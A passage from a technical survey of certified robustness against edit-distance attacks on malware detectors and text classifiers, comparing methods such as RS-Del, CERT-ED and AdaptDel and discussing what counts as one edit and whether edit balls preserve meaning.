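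Raising the deletion rate cannot close this gap. With equal thresholds, certifying 17.2 KB of edits would require a deletion rate of about 99.996%, which would leave only about ten bytes of a 250 KB file.

### Certificates for blocks of bytes

Large attacks often change a few contiguous blocks, and a certificate that assumes this can cover far more bytes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) adapts a 2020 defence against altered patches in images. The adapted defence splits a file into chunks of, say, 512 bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes the majority vote.

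A block of p overwritten bytes can touch at most Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 chunks of size z. Each of those chunks may switch its vote from "malicious" to "benign", which reduces the malicious lead by two, so the block cannot change the verdict if malicious votes lead by at least 2Δ. The certificate uses no random sampling, so it has no error probability.

Added content shifts everything after it, so Gibert and colleagues pad each section of the program to a whole number of chunks. A new block between sections then leaves the other sections' chunks unchanged. The new chunks can add benign votes without removing malicious ones, so the required lead is only Δ.

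They tested this on 77,102 files of at most 1 MB from BODMAS, a collection from 2019 and 2020. With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, clean accuracy was 96.1%. The certified accuracies, in percent, were:

| Size of the change relative to the file | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten block | 93.5 | 88.2 | 80.5 | 62.5 | 0 | – |
| Inserted content | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.6 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 0 |

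For a 250 KB file, 30% is 75 KB, several hundred times the *RS-Del* radius. The chunk vote also works well against scattered substitutions. A vote lead large enough to certify against that 75 KB block allows for nearly 150 spoiled chunks. Since an overwritten byte can spoil only one chunk, the same certificate covers nearly 150 overwritten bytes anywhere in the file.

The certificate does not cover every insertion in an edit ball. Inserting one byte inside a section shifts the rest of that section and can change every chunk from there to the section's end. The certificate therefore covers inserted content only when the addition leaves existing sections in place.

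The published condition for appended bytes also requires one vote too few when a file ends partway through a chunk. For example, a 19-byte file split into ten-byte chunks has two chunks, and in this case both get malicious votes. Δ is 2 for ten appended bytes, so the condition certifies the file. But the new bytes complete the second chunk and start a third, and if both of those chunks get benign votes, the verdict changes. The padding step prevents this when it makes the file end on a chunk boundary, and one vote seldom matters when there are hundreds.

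Gibert and colleagues rightly object that 128 bytes is far too small a radius for real attacks, but their experimental comparison with *RS-Del* is unfair. They cite the original paper for a deletion rate of 3%, although that paper used rates from 90% to 99.9% and ran its attack tests at 97%. They seem to have confused the share deleted with the share kept. At a 3% deletion rate, the largest Levenshtein radius *RS-Del* can certify is zero. Under a combined attack, they found that the chunk detector still caught 85.2% of malware and *RS-Del* caught 66.0%. That result is therefore weak evidence about *RS-Del* as its designers used it.

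Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DRSM*, used the same voting idea with much larger pieces. They divide MalConv's 2 MB input into 4 to 24 windows. The certified figures below are for the smallest change they consider, a block that touches at most two windows:

| Windows | Window size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% |
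| 24 | about 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% |

The certified figures are low because there are few votes. Certifying a file against two altered windows requires a lead of four votes, and the method ignores windows that contain only padding, so it cannot certify a file that fills three windows or fewer. With 24 windows, that rules out every file up to 256 KB. Saha and colleagues also write that their models certify 37% to 64% of files against changes of 200 KB, but in their own test results no model exceeds 54%, even for smaller blocks.

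Saha and colleagues include inserted bytes in their threat model, but the windows sit at fixed positions. A byte inserted near the start can change all of them, so the proof covers only overwriting and appending. In tests, the Disp attack, which spreads changes across the file, succeeded on 89.5% of files against MalConv and on 1% to 42% against the windowed detectors. The researchers did not test an attacker who targets every window.

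### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) limit the kinds of change an attacker can make rather than the number of bytes changed. They argue that size is the wrong limit because nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program and an attacker can make large changes with little effort. Suppose every transformation available to the attacker can only raise the features the detector measures, such as the number of sections, and the detector's score never falls when a feature rises. Then no number of transformations can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one.

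The guarantee has no radius, but it depends entirely on the list of transformations, and an attacker with the source code could lower some of the features. The constraint also reduces detection, which Gimenez and colleagues measure by AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. On their 40 hand-picked features, boosted decision trees reached 92.3% without the constraint and 76.2% with it. The unconstrained trees already resisted the tested attacks on 99% of files, so the constraint's main benefit was the proof, with little visible gain in robustness.

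*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) certifies a Euclidean radius over 2,381 numerical features of a file. This radius cannot be converted into a number of edited bytes, because one edit may change several features by unknown amounts. More fundamentally, the proof uses a radius formula that assumes Gaussian noise on every feature, but the method removes 20% of the feature groups and adds noise to only a tenth of the remaining features. The base classifier therefore receives any given feature unaltered in about 72% of the randomised copies of the file. If the classifier has a cut-off right beside that feature's value, an arbitrarily small change to the feature can reverse most of the votes, so the votes alone cannot justify any positive radius.

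Levenshtein distance remains useful for measuring attacks. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors, including certifiable ones, using Levenshtein distance as the attacker's budget, from a few bytes up to megabytes. Detectors built on expert-designed features held up best overall, both against attacks and on files collected five years after the training data, while most deep networks did well only at first.

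The benchmark may not compare certifiable detectors with the others on equal terms, though. Ponte and colleagues adjusted the other models to a 1% false alarm rate but left the certifiable ones unchanged because they feared invalidating the certificates. That caution was unnecessary for *RS-Del* at least, because its proof works for any base classifier. Huang and colleagues controlled its false alarms by adjusting the base classifier's threshold.

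## What has been certified for text classifiers?

Texts contain far fewer symbols than executable files, so text classifiers need lower deletion rates. A rate of 99.5% worked well on one malware collection, but it would delete every word of a 40-word news item 82% of the time. The lower rates limit the certified radius to a few words.

### Deletion and masking on five datasets

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues tested random deletion on five collections of English text. The classifier had to identify the topic of a news item (AG-News), the sentiment of a film review (IMDB), spam email (Spam-assassin), unreliable news (LUN) or satirical news (SatNews). They further trained RoBERTa, the base classifier, on texts with randomly deleted words, treating each word as one symbol. For each text, they drew 1,000 copies with random deletions to choose the label and 4,000 to compute the certificate,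 as in *RS-Del*.

RanMASK, the masking method, used the same base model, training procedure and number of samples as the method it was compared with. Both methods were tested at rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, and one rate was highlighted for each dataset. The log-cardinality is the base-10 logarithm of the median number of texts in the certified ball.

| Dataset | Average words | Rate | Accuracy, unsmoothed | Accuracy, RanMASK | Accuracy, *CERT-ED* | Median radius, RanMASK | Median radius, *CERT-ED* | Log-cardinality, RanMASK | Log-cardinality, *CERT-ED* |
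|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 | 37.5 | 38.7 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 | 34.5 | 37.9 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 | 47.1 | 54.8 |

Deletion was more accurate than masking on every dataset except AG-News. The median radii differ only on SatNews, where the one-word difference accounts for most of the gap in log-cardinality. RanMASK's radii cover only substitutions, so equal radii do not mean equal protection.

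The highlighted rate for AG-News makes *CERT-ED* look better against RanMASK than a rate of 90% does. At 90%, RanMASK had both a higher median radius (4 versus 3) and higher accuracy (92.4% versus 91.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that masking suits short texts because it preserves their length and the position of each visible word. On longer texts, the many mask symbols may impair the base classifier. At a masking rate of 95%, RanMASK's accuracy on IMDB fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while *CERT-ED* reached 85.6%.

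Raising the deletion rate affected the five datasets very differently. Each cell gives the accuracy of *CERT-ED* and its median radius in words:

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | AG-News | IMDB | Spam-assassin | LUN | SatNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 93.3%, 2 | 89.6%, 1 | 97.8%, 3 | 98.9%, 3 | 95.6%, 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.7%, 3 | 88.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 | 93.2%, 5 |
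| 95% | 13 | 87.8%, 3 | 85.6%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 | 96.1%, 10 | 92.1%, 8 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1%, 0 | 68.0%, 6 | 84.2%, 25 | 86.9%, 19 | 85.8%, 16 |

Accuracy on AG-News collapses at a 99% deletion rate because more than half of the copies of any text of up to 68 words are empty. The majority vote therefore gives these texts the same label as an empty text, which is right about a quarter of the time because there are four topics.

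IMDB and Spam-assassin texts are about equally long, so length does not explain the gap between them. Huang and colleagues point out that a single adjective, or the word "not", can decide the sentiment of a review. At a 90% deletion rate, such a word is missing from 90% of the copies. A spam email probably contains many words that identify it as spam, so a few surviving words are usually enough.

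### How the smoothed classifiers held up under attack

Huang and colleagues also attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset with five published methods. BERT-Attack and TextFooler substitute words, DeepWordBug alters characters inside words, and Clare and BAE-I can insert words. These attacks may make more edits than a certificate covers, so a successful attack does not contradict the certificate.

To save time, the smoothed classifiers voted over only 100 copies, at a rate of 90%. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and running out of time counted as a failure. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier still labelled correctly after three of the attacks:

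| Dataset | Clare, unsmoothed | Clare, RanMASK | Clare, *CERT-ED* | BAE-I, unsmoothed | BAE-I, RanMASK | BAE-I, *CERT-ED* | TextFooler, unsmoothed | TextFooler, RanMASK | TextFooler, *CERT-ED* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 29.5 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 58.5 | 79.6 | 78.1 | 22.1 | 48.5 | 56.1 |
| IMDB | 50.3 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 28.1 | 81.9 | 71.1 | 8.0 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| Spam-assassin | 92.1 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 36.2 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
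| LUN | 91.5 | 93.8 | 95.3 | 80.1 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 64.6 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| SatNews | 84.5 | 91.2 | 93.2 | 58.6 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 50.7 | 80.7 | 83.5 |

*CERT-ED* beat RanMASK in all 15 tests with the substitution and character attacks, by up to 9.3 percentage points. It did worse than RanMASK under Clare and BAE-I on AG-News, IMDB and Spam-assassin, although its certificate covers insertions and RanMASK's does not. Its apparent win under Clare on SatNews is not evidence of robustness, because every Clare attack on the two smoothed classifiers timed out there and the figures are their accuracies without an attack.

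Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the ten-minute time limit. Deletion shortens the copies, which makes *CERT-ED* about three times as fast as RanMASK, so an attacker can try more changes in that time. On AG-News, the Clare attack averaged 8,891 queries to *CERT-ED* and 4,253 to RanMASK. They report no query counts for BAE-I or for the other datasets.

A later experiment supports their explanation. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues limited each attack to 3,000 queries and two hours per text. On 200 IMDB reviews, *CERT-ED* classified 67.5% correctly under Clare and 69.0% under BAE-I, while RanMASK classified 68.0% correctly under both. The gap had disappeared, mostly because RanMASK did much worse than before. They did not repeat the test on AG-News, where *CERT-ED* had trailed furthest under Clare.

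The same experiment included FreeLB, a method that trains a classifier on adversarially altered inputs but provides no certificates. Its accuracy on IMDB was 94% without an attack and 6% under BERT-Attack, compared with 86% and 58% for *CERT-ED*. Under Clare, however, FreeLB's accuracy was 73.5%, higher than that of any of the smoothed classifiers.

### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A fixed deletion rate is a compromise between short and long texts. At 90%, a 40-word text keeps about four words, which may not be enough to identify its topic. A 1,000-word text keeps about 100, probably more than the classifier needs, but its certified radius still cannot exceed 6. *AdaptDel* makes the rate depend on the length. For a text of n words, the deletion rate in the experiments is

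ψ(n) = max { p_min, 1 − k/n },

where p_min is a minimum rate and k is (1 − p_min) times the average text length, rounded down. With a minimum rate of 0.9 and an average length of 228 words, k is 22. A 1,000-word text then gets a rate of 1 − 22/1000 = 0.978.

| Words in the text | Deletion rate | Words kept on average | Largest radius for a fixed rate of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.900 | 4 | 6 |
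| 220 | 0.900 | 22 | 6 |
| 500 | 0.956 | 22 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.978 | 22 | 31 |
| 2,000 | 0.989 | 22 | 62 |

Texts longer than 220 words keep about 22 words on average. For shorter texts, the minimum deletion rate applies. Without this minimum, a 40-word text would have a deletion rate of 0.45, which is too low to certify even one substitution.

The proof becomes harder because an insertion or deletion changes the length of the text, and therefore the rate. With a fixed rate, the probabilities of matching deletion patterns in x and x′ always differ by the same factor. If the rates are ψ for x and ψ′ for x′, the factor for a copy of i words is

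ψ′^(|x′|−i) (1−ψ′)^i / ( ψ^(|x|−i) (1−ψ)^i ),

which depends on i. The confidence μ tells us how often the base classifier gives the winning label, but not whether it does so on short copies or long ones. If x′ has the higher rate, long copies are relatively rarer for x′ than for x, so the worst base classifier gives the winning label on long copies and other labels on short ones.

Finding this worst case is a *bounded knapsack problem*, in which we choose from a limited supply of items, each with a weight and a value. Here, each item is a way of deleting words, its weight is its probability at x, and its value is its probability at x′. The confidence μ fixes the total weight that the winning label must have, and we minimise the total value by taking the items with the least value per unit of weight first. All items that leave i words have the same weight and value, so we only need to add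 up binomial probabilities for each i.

A sudden change in the rate can weaken the guarantee considerably. Suppose the noise keeps 12 words on average from a 229-word text but only 8 from a 230-word text. If μ = 0.99 for the shorter text, the guaranteed confidence after one insertion is 0.84. It would be 0.94 if both texts had the shorter text's rate. The formula for ψ(n) avoids such jumps.

The published bound omits a factor from the weights, which makes it looser but still valid. For the 1,000-word text, the omission lowers the largest possible radius from 31 to about 30.

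### The certification loop and the calibrated version

Because the rate depends only on the length, one calculation covers all neighbours with the same numbers of deletions, insertions and substitutions. For each radius r, starting from zero, the algorithm checks every combination of the three counts that adds up to r. For each combination, it computes the neighbour's length and rate, then a lower bound on the winner's confidence and an upper bound on the runner-up's. It stops at the first combination where the winner's lower bound is not above the runner-up's upper bound.

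Covering every radius up to 30 requires checking 5,456 combinations, which takes little computation compared with running a neural network 5,000 times. Huang and colleagues report that this step takes less than 5% of the total time.

The published pseudocode returns the radius at which the check fails, when it should return the previous one. The paper's text describes the rule correctly, and the reported radii are too small for the experiments to have followed the pseudocode. With a minimum rate of 50%, for example, the mean radius on the Yelp dataset was 0.16, although the classifier labelled 68% of the reviews correctly. The pseudocode would have given nearly all of the correctly labelled reviews a radius of at least 1.

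*AdaptDel+* replaces the formula with rates fitted to data. It groups the training texts by length and searches for the average number of words to keep in each group that gives the largest radius at which certified accuracy is still above a chosen threshold (40% for Yelp and 75% for the other datasets). The base classifier has to work at whatever rates the search selects, so its training uses random rates between 70% and 99%. The search took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one data-centre GPU.

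This procedure can make the rate jump from one group to the next. The certificate remains valid because the bound uses each neighbour's own rate, but texts near the boundary between two groups may get a smaller radius.

### How large is the improvement?

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on Yelp reviews with five possible ratings and on three of the earlier datasets. *CERT-ED* used a deletion rate of 90%, and *AdaptDel* used that as its minimum. Their main results table mislabels two datasets, so the labels below follow their table of minimum deletion rates, which repeats the *AdaptDel* figures.

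| Dataset | Accuracy, *CERT-ED* | Accuracy, *AdaptDel* | Accuracy, *AdaptDel+* | Mean radius, *CERT-ED* | Mean radius, *AdaptDel* | Mean radius, *AdaptDel+* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6% | 57.0% | 56.2% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Spam-assassin | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

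The *AdaptDel* paper reports an average improvement of over 50% in mean radius. *AdaptDel+* improved on *CERT-ED* by 71% on average, but nearly all of that gain came from Spam-assassin and LUN, where the radius more than doubled. The gain was 18% on IMDB and 3% on Yelp. Plain *AdaptDel* improved the mean radius by 14% to 32%, or 23% on average. On Yelp, the median text had no certified edits under any of the methods.

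The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in median certified cardinality. For a text of about 228 words, this amounts to about five more edits, because each extra edit multiplies the size of the ball by 1.0 to 1.6 million at radii from 6 to 12.

Most of those five edits come from deleting more words overall, not from matching the rate to the length. *CERT-ED* also gets a much larger radius if its fixed rate rises from 90% to 95%, as the earlier *CERT-ED* experiments show:

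| Method | Spam-assassin, accuracy | Spam-assassin, log-cardinality | LUN, accuracy | LUN, log-cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CERT-ED*, 90% | 97.8% | 38.7 | 98.2% | 37.7 |
| *CERT-ED*, 95% | 97.8% | 67.0 | 96.1% | 61.4 |
| *AdaptDel*, minimum 95% | 97.7% | 69.8 | 96.2% | 65.7 |
| *AdaptDel+* | 96.9% | 72.7 | 95.1% | 66.9 |

Compared with *CERT-ED* at 95%, *AdaptDel+* gains 5.7 orders of magnitude on Spam-assassin and 5.5 on LUN, or about one edit, but loses about one percentage point of accuracy on each. Medians understate the benefit of adapting the rate, which is mainly for longer-than-average texts.

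Adaptive rates can also save time by shortening the copies of long texts. On Spam-assassin, certification took 13.9 seconds per text for RanMASK, 3.3 for *CERT-ED*, 4.1 for *AdaptDel* and 1.9 for *AdaptDel+*. All four methods ran the base classifier 5,000 times per text.

### Replacing thousands of runs with one

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the number of runs by weakening the guarantee. Their *proxy certificate* runs the base classifier on a single noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the label's score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on a sample of typical inputs, which need no labels. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves a prediction that the full certificate rejects.

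The resulting guarantee is *marginal*, meaning it holds on average over future inputs. The probability that an adversary changes a prediction and the proxy still approves it is at most α, which is 5% by default. An ordinary smoothing certificate limits the error probability for each input separately, but under a marginal guarantee, errors can concentrate on certain kinds of input. In one image experiment, false approvals made up about 6% of all approvals but 12% of those for cats and deer.

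The guarantee also assumes that inputs, before any tampering, resemble the sample used to set the threshold. This assumption is doubtful for a spam filter, because a spammer writes both the original message and the edits. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses where occasional errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

The savings were measured on images. Approval by the proxy takes one run, but choosing the label still takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. To certify more inputs, an operator can run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. This combination reduced computation by a factor of 3.8 at radius zero and 1.3 at the largest radius.

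For text, they used *CERT-ED* with RoBERTa on AG-News. The full certificate covered all edits, while the proxy covered only insertions. All figures are percentages of the test texts:

| Number of edits r | Certified by the full method | Approved by the proxy | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 77.9 | 45.2 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 61.8 | 23.9 | 3.7 |
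| 4 | 38.8 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

A false approval is any approval that the full certificate does not support, so some of these texts may still be robust. The 5% limit applies to false approvals as a share of all texts, not of approved texts. About 6% of approvals are false at one insertion and about 73% at five. Since the proxy approves only 4.5% of texts at five insertions, every approval could be false without breaking the 5% limit. The proof of the insertion guarantee also has the flaw described earlier, because it uses a bound that is valid for deletions.

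If we apply the run counts from the image experiment to these approval rates, using the proxy first and the full certificate as a fallback would reduce the computation needed for certification by a factor of about 3.2 at one insertion. The factor falls to 1.3 at three insertions and 1.05 at five, so the proxy saves little at larger radii.

### Related certificates from 2026

Several other methods from 2026 use similar techniques to certify robustness to changes other than text edits. *SMSR* (2026) protects language model agents that store notes from past sessions for later retrieval. It adapts masking to the retrieved notes, and its guarantee holds when the attacker controls a limited number of those notes, regardless of how many words are changed in them.

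*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies the deletion noise from *RS-Del* to a dataset instead of a text, treating each example as one symbol. It certifies that methods for finding the part of a neural network that handles a given concept give a stable result when someone adds, removes or replaces a limited number of examples.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers classifiers that read a text prompt together with an image. Its text noise replaces random tokens. Without image noise, replacing 10% of the tokens throughout the prompt reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.7%, and replacing 50% reduced it to 3.8%. *CERT-ED* tolerates the loss of 90% of the words on most datasets, partly because its base classifier trains on shortened texts. Random replacements may also do more harm than deletions because they add misleading content.

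When the noise affected only tokens appended to the prompt, accuracy was still 88.8% at a replacement rate of 50%. The certificate therefore uses this narrower setting and does not cover attackers who edit the original prompt.

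## What should count as one edit, and do a few edits preserve the meaning?

A certified radius of 6 covers six byte edits in *RS-Del* and six word edits in *CERT-ED*. To compare the two, we need to know how many edits in one unit a change in the other unit can require.

### Characters, words and tokens

Here are four ways to alter the review "The acting was superb", with their cost in each unit:

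| Change | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| replace "superb" with "dismal" | 6 | 1 |
| misspell "superb" as "suberb" | 1 | 1 |
| insert "not" before "superb" | 4 | 1 |
| delete the space before "superb" | 1 | 2 |

The last change counts as two word edits because "was" and "superb" disappear and "wassuperb" takes their place. Byte counts match character counts here, since an English letter takes one byte in the usual encoding. A Russian letter takes two, so replacing a six-letter Russian word can take up to 12 byte edits. The number of token edits depends on the model's vocabulary. If "superb" is a single token and the model splits "suberb" into "sub" and "erb", the misspelling counts as two token edits.

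A certificate in words can be converted into one in characters. A single character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so a radius of 6 words guarantees a radius of at least 3 characters, as long as the classifier ignores extra spaces. If the adversary doesn't add or remove spaces, each character edit changes at most one word, so a radius of 6 words also guarantees a radius of 6 characters.

The conversion fails in the other direction, from character edits to word edits, because inserting a word of L letters takes L + 1 character edits and the adversary can choose a word of any length. A radius of six character edits covers replacing "superb" with "dismal", but not deleting "superb" together with its space, which takes seven.

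A certificate can count edits in different units from those the model reads. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues define edit distance using the *adversary's tokenizer*, which splits text into the units the adversary edits. This tokenizer splits at spaces, while RoBERTa applies its own tokenizer to the text left after random deletions. The certificate is still sound because the proof relies only on the original and edited texts sometimes becoming identical after deletions. The model gives identical texts the same label, however it tokenizes them.

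The proof applies to edits of whatever unit the noise deletes. Deleting characters at random would give a certificate in characters, but it would leave the base classifier little usable text. At a deletion rate of 90%, a six-letter word survives intact in one copy in a million.

### Machine instructions

Malware authors usually change whole instructions, and a single instruction can take up several bytes. In one example in *RS-Del*, the bytes 131, 236 and 92 form an instruction that subtracts a number from a register. Huang and colleagues used Ghidra, a program that translates machine code into readable instructions, to group such bytes into chunks. Bytes that do not belong to an instruction remain separate. The noise then deletes whole chunks, and the radius is measured in chunks.

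Using chunks instead of bytes as the unit hardly changed the results on Sleipnir2. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median radius was 137 with either unit, because the deletion rate sets the maximum radius regardless of the unit. Clean accuracy at that rate was 96.8% with chunks and 96.5% with bytes. The largest difference in accuracy was at a deletion rate of 99.9%, where chunks reached 86.1% and bytes 83.7%. Certifying the test set at a rate of 95% took 140 hours with chunks and 65 hours with bytes.

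Huang and colleagues consider the chunk certificate arguably stronger because a chunk may contain several bytes. This is true for an attacker who replaces instructions. But their figures for the radius as a share of sequence length imply that a typical file has about 250,000 bytes and 232,000 chunks, so most chunks must be single bytes. A radius of 137 chunks covers about 137 bytes against an attacker who edits the file's header or appends data.

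A chunk certificate does not convert into a byte certificate either. Instructions on ordinary PCs vary in length, so changing one byte can move the boundaries of the instructions after it and so can count as several chunk edits.

### Swaps, moves and bursts

Typists often swap neighbouring letters, as in "form" for "from". Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts such a swap as one operation, while Levenshtein distance counts it as two. A Levenshtein certificate of radius 6 therefore seems to cover only three swaps.

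For random deletion, the true figure is six. Deleting the r from either "form" or "from" leaves "fom", so the noise has to remove only one letter from each word to make them identical. In the longest-common-subsequence bound, each word has one symbol outside the shared part, just as with a single substitution. The same holds for several swaps and for swaps mixed with other edits, so the published Levenshtein radii for random deletion are also valid when a swap counts as one edit. They even cover moving a word from the start of a text to the end as one edit, because deleting that word from both versions makes them identical.

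Moving a block takes more edits. If the adversary moves a paragraph of 50 words past a longer one, the noise has to delete all 50 words, so the move uses 50 edits of the radius. An alternative is to count any block move as one operation. *Faster Privacy-Preserving Computation of Edit Distance with Moves* (2019) defines such a distance and cites a theorem of Shapira and Storer that computing it is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known or expected. *Pairwise sequence alignment with block and character edit operations* (2023), which is about genomes, notes that some related problems become tractable if the matched blocks may overlap or leave gaps.

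Counting each block operation as one edit would describe some malware attacks much better than counting byte edits. The Disp attack moves pieces of code to a new section, and GAMMA appends whole sections from harmless programs, so both take far fewer block operations than byte edits. But deleting bytes independently is a poor defence against large blocks. Even when each byte has a 99.5% chance of deletion, fewer than 1% of copies lose every byte of an inserted 1,000-byte block. Gibert and colleagues' method, which classifies chunks of a file and takes a vote, handles blocks better because one block can affect only a limited number of votes.

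Coding theorists study a more restricted operation, the *burst*, which inserts or deletes a fixed number b of consecutive symbols. Xi and colleagues mention DNA storage and document synchronization as applications. One burst insertion can produce q^(b−1) times as many sequences as inserting a single symbol, but far fewer than b separate insertions can. For a 10,000-byte file and b = 4, separate insertions can produce about 40 billion times as many sequences as a burst. A certificate for bursts would therefore need to cover far fewer sequences than a Levenshtein certificate of radius 4.

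### Edits with different weights

Some edits are more likely than others, and a *weighted edit distance* can give them different weights. In *Edit Distance Approximation* (Gorbachev, 2026), the weight of each deletion, insertion or replacement depends on the symbols involved. The usual dynamic-programming table still computes the distance exactly in quadratic time.

Faster approximation is possible when the weights form a *metric*, meaning that they are the same in both directions and that changing one symbol into another directly never has a higher total weight than going through a third. Some weights used in practice are not metric, such as those biologists derive from the BLOSUM tables to compare proteins. Gorbachev proves that, for general weights, even a rough approximation needs about quadratic time, though the proof assumes a standard conjecture when the alphabet is small. When every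 edit has weight 1, an algorithm that OpenAI announced in October 2026 approximates the distance as closely as desired in nearly linear time.

A Levenshtein certificate already gives some protection under any weights. If the smallest weight of any edit is c, an adversary with a budget of W can make at most W/c edits, so a Levenshtein radius of r covers every budget up to cr. This can be wasteful. Suppose that hitting a neighbouring key has weight 1 and any other edit has weight 3. A Levenshtein radius of 6 covers a budget of 6, which allows six neighbouring-key errors or only two other edits. But the certificate covers any six edits, and the classifier may have given up accuracy to achieve that.

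LipsLev comes close to certifying a weighted distance directly. Its ERP distance weights a substitution by the distance between the two characters' embeddings, and the method then converts the result to Levenshtein distance using the edit with the largest weight. Without that conversion, a text would have a larger certified radius for substitutions between similar characters. Insertions and deletions would still need the correction described earlier.

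For simpler models, the user can specify the cost function. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) verifies classifiers that are *register automata*, finite-state machines that can also store values from the sequence. A second automaton reads the original and altered sequences and adds up the cost of the changes. The method then searches for an altered sequence of any length that changes the classifier's answer at a total cost below the budget. It applies to automata, so a neural network would first have to be replaced by one.

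### When one edit changes the right answer

No choice of unit or weights guarantees that all the sequences in a ball should have the same label. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". "He likes cat" is positive and "He hates cat" is negative, but a sentiment classifier certified at radius 1 around "He likes cat" gives both the same label, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

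At a deletion rate of 90%, random deletion produces this error regardless of the base classifier, because texts this short all get the label of the empty text. For a three-word text, that label gets at least 73% of the votes, enough to certify a radius of 2. The result counts as a success in certified accuracy whenever the label is right for the test sentence, even though the certificate proves that a neighbouring sentence gets the wrong label.

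Counting characters helps a little, because turning "likes" into "hates" takes three edits. But "This is now safe" and "This is not safe" differ by one letter.

The problem is worse for some tasks than for others. One word can decide the sentiment of a film review, while Huang and colleagues note in *CERT-ED* that detecting fake news typically relies on features spread over the whole article. Certified radii are smaller for film reviews than for unreliable news, perhaps partly because the classifier is correctly sensitive to words such as "not". Even in a news article, though, changing one name or number can make a true report false.

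In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) describe this difficulty for distances in general. They call a distance *aligned* with a task if every input with the same true label as x is closer to x than any input with a different true label. If the distance is not aligned, some inputs have no suitable radius, because any radius large enough to include every change that preserves the true label also includes changes that alter it.

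Tramèr and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. One published model had a certified accuracy of 87% within a given distance. They altered images within that distance so that people would read a different digit, for example by turning a 3 into a 5. The model agreed with human labels on 60% of the images altered by their program and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates were valid, but the model kept its original answer when the correct answer had changed.

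### The same meaning at a large distance

Sentences with similar meanings can also be far apart in edit distance. "Felines delight him" means roughly the same as "He likes cat" but shares no words with it, so the word-level distance is 3. A ball of radius 2 around "He likes cat" therefore excludes this paraphrase but includes "He hates cat", which is one edit away.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues cite attacks that rephrase whole sentences, typically with a language model. At the highlighted deletion rates, the largest median certified radius on their five datasets was 8 words, and rewording one 20-word sentence may take more edits than that. They concede that edit distance is a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

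### Does it matter if the ball is too large?

In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues argue that covering files that would not run, or would no longer be malicious, only makes the certificate stronger than necessary.

This works for a broken file, because it matters little how the detector labels it, but not for "He hates cat", an ordinary sentence with its own correct label. A proof that the answer never changes over a larger set is mathematically stronger, but undesirable if the answer should change.

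Malware detection can have the same problem when the certified file is harmless. Suppose a program downloads updates from an address stored in the file, and an attacker replaces that address with one that supplies malware. The change might take fewer than 128 bytes, in which case a certificate of radius 128 around the original file would guarantee that the detector misses the altered one. Lowering the threshold for classifying a file as malicious reduces this risk because it shrinks the certified radius for harmless files.

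### Does edit distance measure the attacker's effort?

A distance doesn't have to measure changes in meaning if it measures how much effort an attack takes. Huang and colleagues argue that edit distance does this for attacks that make small edits in repeated rounds.

That may hold within one attack, but their experiments show that it does not across attacks. They allowed each attack up to 200 rounds, and the median distances ranged from 17 bytes to 2.1 MB, a factor of more than 100,000. Copying a large section from another program is easy to automate, so a large distance does not imply much work. The same is true of text, since one request to a language model is enough to rephrase a paragraph.

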